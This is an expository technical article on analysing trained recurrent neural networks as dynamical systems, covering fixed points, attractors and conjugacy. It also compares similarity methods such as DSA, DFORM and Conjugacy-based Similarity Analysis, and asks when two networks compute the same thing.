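# Recurrent neural networks with equivalent dynamics but different computations

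## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems with inputs and outputs

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is an artificial neural network whose next state depends on its present state as well as its present input. This feedback gives it memory, because an input that ended long ago can still affect the output through its effect on later states. Engineers train RNNs to process sequences such as sentences, and neuroscientists train them on laboratory tasks to model brain circuits. In both fields, training specifies what the network should do but not how it should do it. To find out how a trained network works, Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed treating it as a dynamical system, locating the states at which it comes to rest, and studying the motion around them.

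Two networks can share the same description of their dynamics and still differ in how inputs affect them, how well they withstand noise, or what they output for inputs absent from training. Equivalent dynamics and equivalent computation must therefore be shown separately.

### The state equation

The state of a network with N units is a list of N numbers, x, which one can picture as a point in an N-dimensional state space. In continuous time the network obeys

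dx/dt = f(x, u),  y = g(x)

where u is the input, f gives the velocity of the state, and g, the readout, turns the state into the output y. Many networks run in discrete steps instead, with x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t+1)), and nearly everything below carries over.

*Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) uses a pendulum as its introductory example. The pendulum's state consists of its position and velocity, and the equation of motion determines its whole path from any starting state. Its autonomous dynamics are the way the state changes when the input is absent or held constant. A push with a finger is an input. The push moves the state off its autonomous path, and when it ends, the state follows the autonomous dynamics again from wherever the push left it. Brief input pulses act on a recurrent network in the same way.

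A common form of network, leaving out bias terms, is

dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x) + Bu,  y = C tanh(x)

Here tanh squashes each unit's activity to between −1 and 1. The matrix W connects the units to one another and sets the internal dynamics, B is the input coupling, and C is the readout. A modeller can change any one of these matrices without changing the others.

In some designs, this division is less clear. If a network feeds its output back into itself, C also becomes part of the internal dynamics, as in Sussillo and Barak's memory network, described below. In gated networks such as the LSTM and GRU, the input also affects how much of its old state each unit keeps, so the input does not enter as a separate added term.

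An input that keeps changing raises a further difficulty, because the rule that updates the state changes with it. Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* that the theory of input-free systems cannot cover a network's responses to the full range of possible inputs. Most published analyses still start with no input or a constant input, because the mathematics for those cases is far better developed.

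### Fixed points and the motion near them

Hold the input at a constant value u\*. A fixed point is a state x\* that the dynamics leave unchanged, so f(x\*, u\*) = 0. To see what happens close by, displace the state by a small amount δ and keep only the first-order term of the Taylor expansion:

dδ/dt ≈ Jδ, with Jᵢⱼ = ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ evaluated at x\*

The matrix J is the Jacobian. Its eigenvectors are the directions that J only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and the eigenvalue λ of each is the factor by which J scales it. Displacements along different eigenvectors, called modes, evolve independently.

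| Small displacement along the mode | Continuous time (multiplied by e^(λt)) | Discrete time (multiplied by λ at each step) |
|---|---|---|
| Dies away | real part of λ below 0 | size of λ below 1 |
| Grows | real part of λ above 0 | size of λ above 1 |
| Persists, to first order | real part of λ equal to 0 | size of λ equal to 1 |

The magnitude of the real part determines how fast a displacement shrinks or grows, so a displacement shrinks much faster with λ = −2 than with λ = −0.01. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and make the state rotate as it approaches or leaves the fixed point. In continuous time, the frequency of this rotation equals the imaginary part.

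If every mode decays, the fixed point is stable. If some modes decay and others grow, it is a saddle. Miller (2016), in *Dynamical systems, attractors, and neural circuits*, explains the name with the example of a saddle on a mountain ridge, where a ball rolls in from higher ground along the ridge and then off towards the valley on one side or the other.

Sussillo and Barak give a two-dimensional system that shows both kinds of point:

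dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂,  dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

Both velocities are zero at (0, 0), (1, 1/2) and (−1, −1/2). At the origin the Jacobian has rows (0, 1) and (1/2, −1) and eigenvalues of about 0.37 and −1.37, so the origin is a saddle. At each of the other two points both eigenvalues are −1, so those points are stable. A state that starts near the saddle drifts slowly away along the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue and ends at one of the two stable points, depending on which side of the saddle it started on.

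*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) cites the Hartman–Grobman theorem as the theoretical support for analyzing a network through its linear approximation. According to the theorem, a nonlinear system near a fixed point behaves qualitatively like its linearization, provided that no eigenvalue has a real part of exactly zero. The guarantee holds only near the fixed point and does not cover modes that neither grow nor decay, which a network needs to hold a continuously graded value.

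### Attractors, basins and slow regions

An attractor is a set of states to which nearby states converge, and its basin is the set of starting states that end there. The simplest attractor is a stable fixed point. One of Miller's circuits has two units, each of which excites itself and inhibits the other. While the second unit is silent, the first unit's firing rate falls to zero if it is below 50 Hz and climbs to 100 Hz if it is above. The circuit has three stable states (both units silent, or either one active). A current pulse that moves the circuit into another basin therefore has an effect that lasts after the pulse ends, which serves as a memory of the pulse.

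The boundary between two basins often runs through a saddle. If the saddle has a single growing direction, the states that flow into it form a surface with one dimension fewer than the state space, which can separate the two sides. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) presents numerical evidence for such boundaries in a Hopfield network, a type designed to store patterns as attractors, and *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) computes them in networks of piecewise-linear units. In one small example from the second paper, the boundary belongs to a saddle cycle that repeats every three or four steps, so a list of fixed points alone would not show where the boundary comes from.

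A complete list of fixed points does not determine the shape of the boundary between basins of attraction away from those points. Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, trace the boundary directly by fitting a function of the state that grows exponentially along every trajectory and so can stay at zero only on the boundary. In a three-unit network trained to remember two bits, a push straight toward the target attractor failed to move the state into its basin, but a push of equal size succeeded when they used the computed boundary to choose its direction.

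Some attractors are limit cycles, which are closed loops that the state keeps travelling around. A stable limit cycle draws in nearby states. Dabholkar and Barak construct an oscillator with stable cycles of radius 1 and 3, separated by an unstable cycle of radius 2. This system has two basins of attraction but no fixed points for fixed-point analysis to examine.

A continuous attractor is a connected line, ring or surface of fixed points that attracts nearby states. On a line attractor, the state stays wherever an input has put it, so its position can store a graded quantity such as an accumulated total. A ring attractor suits a variable that wraps around, such as a compass heading. The state stays put on the ring instead of circulating as it would on a limit cycle. The network corrects disturbances away from a line attractor but not along it, which Miller calls marginal stability. Noise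 along the line therefore accumulates as a random walk whose variance grows in proportion to time. Exact continuous attractors also need a symmetry or finely tuned connections, and small changes to the connections generally leave a curve or surface called a slow manifold instead. The state approaches a slow manifold much faster than it drifts along it.

For practical purposes a very slow state may do the work of a fixed point. Sussillo and Barak show how one can arise with the system

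dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + 1/4 + a),  dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

For negative a, the system has two fixed points, one stable and one a saddle. They merge as a rises to zero and disappear for positive a. When a is small and positive, the velocity at (1/2, 1/2 + a/2) is only −a/2 in each coordinate, and trajectories from a wide area still funnel through this slow point, which is called a ghost of the two fixed points. The Jacobian there has eigenvalues 0 and −2 (the paper prints −√2), so trajectories are attracted quickly in one direction and drift slowly in the other. Linearization at a slow point remains useful as long as the linear term Jδ is larger than both the velocity at that point and the second-order term of the expansion.

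### Finding the fixed points of a trained network

Running a network forward until it settles finds its stable fixed points, and running it backward finds those that repel in every direction. Neither finds saddles. Sussillo and Barak's solution is to turn the search into a minimization of

q(x) = ½ |f(x, u\*)|²

which is half the squared speed of the state. It equals zero at fixed points of every kind and is positive everywhere else. The procedure records states that the network visits while it performs its task, starts a numerical minimizer from a random selection of them, and computes the Jacobian at each point where q ends up at zero. A run may also end in a local minimum above zero. This is a ghost, and its Jacobian must have a zero eigenvalue. To map a slow region one stops each run as soon as q drops below a chosen cut-off.

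The last option matters most in their network of 100 units, trained to output the average of the last two input pulses. The search found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, with q at or below 0.0001, and only two true fixed points. A designer would probably build a plane of fixed points instead, with one dimension for each remembered value. Within a trial, the sheet hardly differed from such a plane, because an ordinary trial lasted about 30 seconds and simulating the drift along the sheet took runs of 1,000 seconds.

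Each fixed point found by such a search is defined relative to the input used in the search. Researchers usually set the input to zero when inputs are brief pulses and they want to know what the network remembers between them. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) does the same for networks that read text. Sussillo and Barak also trained a network to produce a sine wave at whichever of 51 frequencies a constant input specified, and they kept that input on during the search. For each frequency, they found a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation that disappears when the input is removed. It had two growing modes whose imaginary part closely matched the target frequency.

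Whether a point counts as fixed also depends on a tolerance. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) accepts a point when its squared speed is below 10⁻¹⁰. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* sets the limit at q < 0.0001, a value at which Sussillo and Barak had spoken only of slow points. The two thresholds are not strictly comparable, because q is summed over units and depends on the unit of time, but the papers do use the term differently. The set of fixed points reported for a trained network is therefore a measurement with limited resolution, and the search is not guaranteed to find them all.

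### A three-bit memory as the standard picture

The method's best-known application is the analysis of a three-bit flip-flop. The network receives three input channels, each usually zero but occasionally carrying a pulse of +1 or −1. Each of its three outputs must hold the sign of the last pulse on its own channel and ignore the other two channels, so there are 2³ = 8 possible combinations of signs to remember.

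One can build an idealized solution by hand from three independent copies of dx/dt = x − x³, a one-dimensional system with stable points at −1 and 1 and an unstable point at 0. The combined system has 27 fixed points. Eight are stable and form the corners of a cube. Twelve are saddles with one unstable direction, at the midpoints of the edges, and six are saddles with two unstable directions, at the centres of the faces. The last point, at the centre of the cube, is unstable in all three directions. To flip one bit, a pulse has to push the state along an edge past its midpoint.

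Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units on the task, searched for fixed points from 600 starting states, and found 26. Eight were stable, one for each stored pattern. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction, and the remaining two had four unstable directions each and "no obvious utility". To test whether the saddles took part in switching, they chose one transition and raised the pulse from zero to full strength in small steps. As the pulse passed through intermediate strengths, the state came closer to a saddle, and beyond a certain strength the state crossed over and settled at the new memory. This is direct evidence that the saddle takes part in switching, and it is stronger evidence than the saddle's position in a plot would have been.

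The list of 26 fixed points is almost certainly incomplete. In a network of this form, the term −x dominates far from the origin. The Poincaré–Hopf theorem then implies that the number of fixed points with an even number of growing directions, minus the number with an odd number, must equal 1, unless some point has a zero eigenvalue. The idealized cube satisfies this, with 8 + 6 − 12 − 1 = 1. The trained network gives 8 + 2 − 16 = −6, so it should have at least seven more fixed points, which may well lie far from any state that the network visits in use.

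In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise on thousands of networks. Their representative example again has eight stable points at the corners of a cube, this time with saddles between them that have one, two or three growing directions. They report that this arrangement is very similar across architectures. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) concludes from such results that networks trained on the same task converge to "dynamically equivalent solutions".

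With zero input and no feedback from the output, the fixed points of the common network above are the solutions of x = W tanh(x), and the Jacobian at each one depends only on W and x. Neither depends on the input coupling B or the readout C. Two networks can therefore share the same fixed points and Jacobians but differ in B and C, which leaves open whether they work in the same way.

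## What it means for two networks to have equivalent dynamics

Researchers often call two trained networks dynamically equivalent because their fixed points look alike. Dynamical systems theory has several stricter definitions, and two systems can be equivalent under one definition but not another. The definitions below assume constant input, so one network obeys dx/dt = f(x) and the other obeys dy/dt = g(y).

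### Definitions from weakest to strongest

The weakest comparison counts the fixed points of each network and the growing modes at each one. A fuller comparison also records where trajectories end up after leaving a fixed point. This gives a graph with an arrow from each saddle to every attractor that its outgoing trajectories reach. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (Chen, Vedovati and colleagues, 2025) describes how Maheswaranathan and colleagues quantified this kind of comparison by perturbing networks around their unstable fixed points and tabulating the probability of each transition.

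The stricter definitions need a relabelling h, which pairs every state of the first network with a state of the second. For orbital equivalence, h must be continuous, have a continuous inverse, and carry each trajectory onto a trajectory that runs in the same direction. Speeds along the trajectories may differ. Topological conjugacy adds the timing. Running the first network for t seconds and then relabelling the state must give the same result as relabelling first and then running the second network for t seconds. For networks that run in discrete steps, with next-state maps F and G, the condition is

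h(F(x)) = G(h(x)) for every state x.

All the systems topologically conjugate to a given one form its conjugacy class.

Smooth conjugacy also requires h and its inverse to be differentiable. The chain rule then gives Dh(x) f(x) = g(h(x)), where Dh(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of h. Differentiating once more at a fixed point x\*, where f is zero, gives

J_g = H J_f H⁻¹, with H = Dh(x\*).

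Two matrices that satisfy this relation have the same eigenvalues, so smooth conjugacy preserves the growth or decay rate and the rotation frequency of every mode at every fixed point.

Linear equivalence restricts h to multiplication by an invertible matrix, y = Hx. Chen and colleagues give the example of the network dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x), where W is invertible. Setting y = W⁻¹x turns it into dy/dt = −y + tanh(Wy), another standard form of recurrent network, so the two forms are linearly equivalent. Orthogonal equivalence further restricts H to rotations and reflections.

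| Equivalence | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Same fixed-point list | Number of fixed points and of growing modes at each | Where trajectories lead, limit cycles, all timing |
| Same connection graph | Also which fixed points trajectories connect | Limit cycles, shapes of basins, all timing |
| Orbital equivalence | All attractors, cycles and basins, up to continuous deformation | All timing, including the periods of cycles |
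| Topological conjugacy | Also the periods of cycles | Rates of decay and growth, distances |
| Smooth conjugacy | Also the eigenvalues at fixed points | Distances, angles, straight lines |
| Linear equivalence | Also straight lines and proportions along them | Distances and angles |
| Orthogonal equivalence | Also distances, angles and speeds | Which unit carries which signal |

Smooth orbital equivalence, the definition Chen and colleagues use, does not fit this order. It requires that Dh(x) f(x) = c(x) g(h(x)), where c(x) can be any smooth positive function. It preserves the ratios between eigenvalues at a fixed point, which topological conjugacy can change, but it can change the periods of limit cycles, which topological conjugacy preserves.

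### Matching fixed points without matching dynamics

Sussillo and Barak's two-dimensional example has one saddle and two stable points, and the saddle's two outgoing trajectories end at different stable points. The following system, written in polar coordinates, has the same list:

dr/dt = r(r² − 1)(4 − r²),  dθ/dt = 4 − r² + r sin θ

This system has stable points at the origin and at r = 2, θ = π, and a saddle at r = 2, θ = 0. The two trajectories that leave the saddle follow the circle of radius 2 in opposite directions and end at the same stable point. An unstable limit cycle of radius 1 encloses the basin of the origin. In a memory built on Sussillo and Barak's system, a pulse that pushes the state past the saddle changes the stored memory, but in this system the same kind of pulse returns the state to its original memory by the other side of the circle.

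The graph can also match when the dynamics do not. The Van der Pol oscillator,

dx/dt = y,  dy/dt = μ(1 − x²)y − x,

has a single fixed point at the origin. For positive μ the point is unstable, and a stable limit cycle surrounds it. Now delete the nonlinear term, which leaves dy/dt = μy − x. The fixed point is still the only one and its Jacobian has not changed (for μ = 1 both systems have eigenvalues of about 0.5 ± 0.87i), but trajectories now spiral outwards forever. A continuous relabelling carries closed loops to closed loops, and the linear system has none, so the two systems are not even orbitally equivalent. A fixed-point search would return identical reports for both.

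A search for fixed points in a trained network can also miss some, as it did in the three-bit memory network. Finding the same number in two networks would therefore be little evidence that they are equivalent, even in the weakest sense.

### What topological conjugacy leaves out

If two linear systems of the form dx/dt = Ax have no eigenvalues with a real part of zero, they are topologically conjugate exactly when they have the same number of decaying modes and the same number of growing modes. Only the signs of the eigenvalues' real parts matter. This result is part of a complete classification of linear systems that *Topological Conjugacy of Non-hyperbolic Linear Flows* (2017) credits to Kuiper and, independently, Ladis, both in 1973.

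The simplest illustration is a single leaky unit, whose activity decays with time constant T:

dx/dt = −x/T, so x(t) = x(0) e^(−t/T)

Compare a fast unit with T = 0.01 s and a slow unit with T = 10 s. Each has one decaying mode, so a conjugacy must exist, and one can write it down:

h(x) = sign(x) |x|^0.001

If the fast unit starts at x, its state after t seconds is x e^(−100t), which h maps to sign(x) |x|^0.001 e^(−0.1t). The slow unit, started at h(x), reaches the same value after t seconds because it decays by a factor of e^(−0.1t). Both h and its inverse, sign(y) |y|^1000, are continuous, so the two units belong to the same conjugacy class.

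After one second, the fast unit retains e^(−100) of its initial state, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, while the slow unit retains about 90%. Only the slow unit can serve as a memory lasting one second.

The map achieves this by extreme stretching near zero. It sends every state of the fast unit between e^(−100) and 1 to a state of the slow unit between 0.905 and 1. The slope of h grows without limit as x approaches zero, so h is not differentiable there. No other map could give a smooth conjugacy either, because that would require the two eigenvalues, −100 and −0.1 per second, to be equal. Because of the stretching, a tiny disturbance to the fast unit near zero corresponds to a large one in the slow unit, which matters once there is noise.

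The same problem arises in nonlinear networks. Chen and colleagues cite Lan and Mezić's extension of the Hartman–Grobman theorem, under which a system is topologically conjugate to its linearization throughout the basin of a stable fixed point, not only near the point. Combined with the classification of linear systems, this implies that any two networks with N units are topologically conjugate inside such basins, whatever their time constants (again leaving aside eigenvalues with zero real part). For two memories built from stable fixed points, conjugacy constrains how the basins fit together but not how fast each memory settles.

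Eigenvalues with zero real part need separate treatment, and networks that store graded values depend on them. For two linear systems to be equivalent, a linear change of coordinates must match the parts of the systems that correspond to these eigenvalues. Chen and colleagues require only that the systems have the same number of eigenvalues with positive, negative and zero real parts, which counts some systems with different dynamics as equivalent. For example, a two-unit system with dx/dt = 0 keeps any pair of numbers indefinitely, while one whose state rotates at constant speed keeps changing, yet both have two eigenvalues with zero real part.

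Topological conjugacy can separate two units that behave almost identically. A unit with dx/dt = 0 retains its state indefinitely, and a leaky unit with a time constant of a million seconds retains 99.9999% of its state after one second. An experiment lasting a minute would probably not tell them apart, but they are not conjugate, because the first has a line of fixed points and the second has only one. The leaky unit is, however, conjugate to one that loses its state within a tenth of a second.

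In discrete time, the direction of each step also matters. The maps x → 0.5x and x → −0.5x both halve the state's magnitude, but no continuous relabelling of the line turns one into the other, because only the second swaps the two sides of zero. *Topological Conjugacy of Real Projective Flows* (2013) cites a theorem by Strelcyn that if the states are complex numbers, matching the dimensions of the decaying and growing parts is again enough for equivalence.

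### Koopman operators

For a trained network with hundreds of units, nobody can search through every possible relabelling. Most practical methods instead use the Koopman operator, which Koopman introduced in 1931. Choose an observable, meaning any function φ that assigns a number to each state. The Koopman operator K turns it into a new observable, whose value at x is the value that φ will have one step later:

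(Kφ)(x) = φ(F(x))

This operation is linear even when F is not, because the future value of a sum of observables is the sum of their future values. But K acts on a space of functions, which generally has infinitely many dimensions, so in practice researchers pick a finite set of observables and fit the matrix that best predicts their next values from their present ones. This procedure is called dynamic mode decomposition (DMD).

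A conjugacy h also converts any observable v on the second network into an observable v(h(x)) on the first. Because h(F(x)) = G(h(x)), advancing the first network one step from x and then evaluating v(h(x)) gives the same number as advancing the second one step from h(x) and evaluating v. An eigenfunction of the second network's Koopman operator, which is an observable that the operator only multiplies by a constant, therefore becomes an eigenfunction of the first network's operator with the same eigenvalue. Conjugate systems have the same Koopman eigenvalues in this sense.

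Topological conjugacy guarantees equal eigenvalues only if the observables are transformed along with the states. In the leaky units, the function sign(x)|x|^p is an eigenfunction for any positive p and decays at the rate p/T. With p = 0.001, this observable decays at 0.1 per second in the fast unit, the same rate as the slow unit's activity. An analyst who measured only the activity x and its whole-number powers would miss this match, because the fast unit's rates would be 100, 200 and so on, while the slow unit's would start at 0.1.

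### Dynamical Similarity Analysis

Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, built the most widely discussed comparison of this type, Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA). It needs only recordings of activity. Each observation is stacked with a number of earlier ones, because a long enough history can stand in for variables that nobody measured. A singular value decomposition then reduces the stacked data to r coordinates, and a regression finds the r × r matrix that best predicts the next time step. Calling the matrices of the two networks A₁ and A₂, the distance is

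d = min ‖A₁ − Q A₂ Q⁻¹‖, taken over all orthogonal matrices Q,

where the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. Restricting Q to orthogonal matrices makes d a proper metric, which is helpful for clustering networks.

Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks on the three-bit flip-flop task, with four architectures, two activation functions and two learning rates. They ran all of them on the same 64 input sequences and compared the recorded states in two ways. Comparing the shapes of the trajectories grouped the networks by architecture. DSA gave distances close to zero for all pairs, and a classifier given those distances identified the architecture only slightly better than chance.

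Ostrow and colleagues conclude that the networks have equivalent dynamics and cite Maheswaranathan and colleagues in support. But that earlier work compared arrangements of fixed points, and neither study presented a map h between two of the networks. Ostrow and colleagues measured a small DSA distance on input-driven activity, which is consistent with conjugacy but does not establish it.

DSA can also detect differences in dynamics that average trajectories hide. One test used three noisy systems, one with two attractors, one with a line attractor and one with a single stable point, and adjusted their inputs so that their average trajectories were indistinguishable. DSA separated the three types, but the comparison of shapes did not.

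DSA would distinguish the two leaky units. With one measurement every 0.01 s, the fitted matrices are single numbers, 0.37 for the fast unit and 0.999 for the slow one, so the distance between them is 0.63. This is the right answer for anyone interested in memory, but it is wrong as a test of topological conjugacy because the two units are conjugate.

In *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) sped up the method by choosing r automatically and using faster optimizers. Their version keeps the orthogonal alignment or a close approximation to it.

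### Comparing eigenvalues alone

A simpler option is to drop the alignment and compare only the Koopman eigenvalues. *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics* (Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues, 2023) did this with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of eigenvalues has to move to match another. The systems it compared were training runs, so the state was a network's weights and each step was an update by the learning algorithm.

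As a check, they took two optimization algorithms, online mirror descent and online gradient descent, that a known nonlinear map makes conjugate. The eigenvalues of the two overlapped closely. When they shuffled eigenvalues at random between the algorithms, 25% of the shuffles gave a distance between the spectra at least as large as the real one, so the data gave no reason to think the spectra differed. When they used the bisection method, which is conjugate to neither algorithm, no shuffle gave a distance as large as the real one. They also reported that small networks with 5 and 40 hidden units have non-conjugate training dynamics.

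As Redman and colleagues state the theorem behind the method, systems in the basin of a stable fixed point are topologically conjugate if and only if their Koopman eigenvalues agree. The leaky units are a counterexample if the eigenvalues are the ordinary decay rates. Redman and colleagues also claim that linear systems are conjugate exactly when their eigenvalues are equal, but this describes linear equivalence, and even then repeated eigenvalues can cause exceptions. Different measured eigenvalues are thus evidence against smooth conjugacy, but the systems may still be topologically conjugate.

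### Learning the relabelling directly

Chen and colleagues instead train a neural network to serve as h. Their method, DFORM, requires the equations of both systems, not just recordings. It uses the candidate h to transform the first system's velocity at a sample of states, then measures the angle between the result and the second system's velocity. Training minimizes these angles in both directions, from the first system to the second and back. The score, called orbital similarity, is the average cosine of the angle in whichever direction fits worse, so a perfect match scores 1.

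Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2024), in *DFORM*, first tried the idea on pairs of systems made equivalent by a random linear change of coordinates. The score exceeded 0.99 for 22 of 30 Van der Pol oscillators and for 26 of 30 systems with two stable points and a saddle. An exact map existed in all 60 cases, so a score below 1 can mean that the optimizer missed the map.

The 2025 version combines a linear map with a smooth nonlinear deformation. For Van der Pol oscillators with μ = 0.2 and μ = 2, whose limit cycles have different shapes, the linear part alone scored 0.904 and the full map 0.971. These oscillators are orbitally equivalent, but no smooth map can match them exactly, because trajectories spiral away from the origin when μ = 0.2 and leave it without spiralling when μ = 2. The score measures only how close the fit is, so it cannot establish that an exact match is impossible, since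 both optimization error and a real obstruction can lower it.

Two systems can get a high similarity score without having equivalent dynamics. Chen and colleagues compared a line attractor with perturbed versions that had either one or two stable points. The line attractor scored as quite similar to both groups, although it is equivalent to neither. The researchers regard this as a merit, because systems on either side of a boundary between equivalence classes may behave alike for practical purposes.

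DFORM ignores speed by default. The two leaky units both move towards zero from every state, so the identity map already gives them a perfect score. Chen and colleagues recommend the speed-sensitive setting for continuous attractors and slow manifolds, where speed is part of the function.

Their experiments also show a weakness in methods that compare only linearizations. Some of the fitted maps matched the Jacobians at the origin almost perfectly but put the other fixed points in the wrong places. Many linear maps produce the same transformed Jacobian at a single point, and most of them do not match the whole nonlinear system.

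### Why orthogonal alignment does not test conjugacy

Glaz (2024), in *Efficient pseudometrics for data-driven comparisons of nonlinear dynamical systems*, pointed out that DSA is not guaranteed to return zero for conjugate systems, because it allows only orthogonal alignments. Godara, Tay and Mattar (July 2026), in *Beyond DSA*, extended this objection, arguing that an orthogonal alignment between Koopman matrices is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy.

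To see why it is not necessary, write K₁ and K₂ for the Koopman matrices of two conjugate systems. The conjugacy h converts observables by a matrix P that satisfies

P K₁ = K₂ P.

This P is orthogonal only in special cases, chiefly when h preserves the measure used to define the observables. Even h(x) = 2x gives a P that is not orthogonal, because it doubles lengths. The right alignment can therefore lie outside the set that DSA searches. DSA's preprocessing partly protects against this by rescaling the data so that all r coordinates have equal variance. If no coordinates are cut off, the rescaling removes the effect of any linear change of coordinates, but not of a nonlinear one.

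The argument against sufficiency starts from the fact that most orthogonal matrices do not come from any relabelling of states. Godara and colleagues give the example of a matrix that exchanges a constant observable with a multiple of x. No relabelling can do this, because a constant observable stays the same however the states are relabelled.

They also give a counterexample that better fitting would not fix. It compares two systems in which each time step shifts an infinite sequence of symbols by one place. One system uses two symbols and the other uses three. Their exact, infinite-dimensional Koopman operators match under a unitary transformation, the complex counterpart of an orthogonal one. Yet 2ⁿ sequences return to themselves after n steps in the first system and 3ⁿ in the second. A conjugacy would have to preserve these numbers, so none exists. The example proves that two systems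 can have matching Koopman operators without being conjugate, but both systems are very different from a trained memory network. How often DSA wrongly matches trained memory networks is still unknown.

As a partial remedy, Ostrow and colleagues had suggested letting Q be any invertible matrix when only conjugacy is of interest. The distance is then no longer a metric. It also compares only eigenvalues, at least for matrices without repeated eigenvalues, because an invertible change of coordinates can always match two such matrices with the same spectrum. It would therefore still fail to distinguish non-conjugate systems with equal spectra.

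### Conjugacy-based Similarity Analysis

The replacement that Godara and colleagues propose, Conjugacy-based Similarity Analysis (CSA), begins with a family of candidate relabellings h_θ, where θ stands for one or more adjustable numbers. For each candidate, a least-squares fit finds the matrix P_θ that converts the observables accordingly. The score is the smallest value, over all θ, of

‖P_θ K₁ − K₂ P_θ‖ / ‖P_θ‖.

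Every alignment that CSA considers thus comes from an actual relabelling of states.

Their tests use the logistic map, x → kx(1 − x), on the interval from 0 to 1. They chose ten values of k from 2, where the map settles to a fixed point, to 4, where it is chaotic, and represented each Koopman operator with 25 observables. Then they relabelled the states in a copy of each map using h(x) = x + θ sin(πx). The relabelled maps are conjugate to the originals by construction, so a good method should give the same table of distances after the relabelling as before. As θ rose from 0 to 0.30, the correlation between the two tables fell below 0.5 for DSA and stayed near 1 for CSA. CSA also recovered θ.

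A further test left the maps alone and described one copy with sines and cosines and the other with polynomials. The two copies are the same system in different terms:

| Agreement with the original distances | CSA | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation (1 is perfect) | 0.977 | 0.671 |
| Normalized error (0 is perfect) | 0.212 | 0.741 |

DSA normally works with time-delayed recordings rather than observables chosen by hand, so Godara and colleagues ran a third test with such recordings, on a map that contracts towards the middle of the interval. As they applied stronger relabellings to the map, the DSA distance, divided by √r, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8. The CSA distance never exceeded about 0.08.

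In each of these experiments, CSA searched a family that contained the true map. Godara and colleagues say they chose this design to separate the question of which alignments to allow from that of how to find them. For two trained networks, nobody knows the true map or a small family that includes it, so a high CSA score could mean either that the networks are not conjugate or that the family was too narrow. They suggest invertible neural networks as a richer family, but they tested CSA only on one-dimensional maps, not on recurrent networks.

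The family of maps searched also determines which equivalence CSA tests. In the contraction experiment, the state's distance from the centre was multiplied by 0.5 at each step in some systems and by 0.8 in others. These two contractions are topologically conjugate through a power map like the one for the leaky units. But Godara and colleagues searched only smooth maps with smooth inverses, which preserve the contraction factor. CSA then tests smooth conjugacy, which is more useful for networks that must hold information over time.

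### Conjugacy for networks with inputs

None of the definitions so far involves a changing input. DSA does use activity recorded while inputs arrive, but it fits one matrix to everything, and the effects of the inputs end up mixed with those of the internal dynamics (a later extension, InputDSA, estimates the two separately). Cotler, Tai and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding*, write down a version of conjugacy that includes the input u. In the notation used here it is

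h(F(x, u)) = G(h(x), u) for every state x and every input u.

When networks receive input, a single relabelling h has to work for all inputs. The two leaky units are topologically conjugate without input, but they don't meet this stricter requirement. With an input u, each unit follows dx/dt = −x/T + u. Under a constant input the state settles at uT, which is 0.01u for the fast unit and 10u for the slow one. A conjugacy maps fixed points to fixed points, so h must send 0.01u to 10u for every u, which means h(x) = 1000x. This map is smooth, and a smooth conjugacy would preserve the decay rate. The units decay at different rates, so h cannot be a conjugacy.

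Cotler and colleagues came to this definition through a method that trains one large network to imitate the hidden states and outputs of many smaller ones. They applied it to 20 networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative, ten trained on all the available data and ten on half of it. The networks formed two clusters according to the amount of data, and the line attractors within a cluster had very similar shapes. Cotler and colleagues speculate that networks in the same cluster may be topologically conjugate. Their method fits a map from the large network's states to those of each smaller network, but it does not require the map to be invertible, and they did not test whether it is.

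## What it means for two networks to compute the same thing

Cotler and colleagues' condition requires the internal states of two networks to match under every input but does not constrain the readout, so two networks can satisfy it and still give different outputs. Whether two networks compute the same thing depends on which inputs count and whether anything besides the output has to match.

### Four standards

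The weakest standard is training agreement, which requires two networks to give the same outputs, within some tolerance, on the inputs used in training. A low training error establishes no more than this. In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 10,000 networks from random initial weights, each with two tanh units and no input, to go from the state (1, 0) to (0, 1) in 10 time units. The solutions differed qualitatively. Some have a stable fixed point near the target, some have a limit cycle that passes near it, and in others the state passes through the target and then decays to zero. All of them are near the target at time 10, which is all that training agreement requires here, but only those with the stable fixed point stay there.

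Two networks are input-output equivalent if they produce the same output for every possible input sequence. Finite testing cannot establish this, but trained networks may still achieve it. In the streaming parity task, for example, a network receives a string of bits and outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Networks trained on this task can extrapolate far beyond their training data. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, treat unlimited generalization as a sign that a network has learned an algorithm.

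Step-by-step equivalence also requires the states between input and output to correspond. Perturbation equivalence requires the two networks to produce the same output after the same disturbance to their internal states.

Networks that do equally well in training but extrapolate differently are not input-output equivalent. Networks that share an attractor but route irrelevant inputs differently, as happens in context-dependent integration, are not step-by-step equivalent. Two networks that store the same memory, one in discrete attractors and the other on a slow manifold, are not step-by-step equivalent either, and their outputs will usually differ too if the delay is long enough. Networks with the same noise-free dynamics but different tolerance of noise are not perturbation equivalent.

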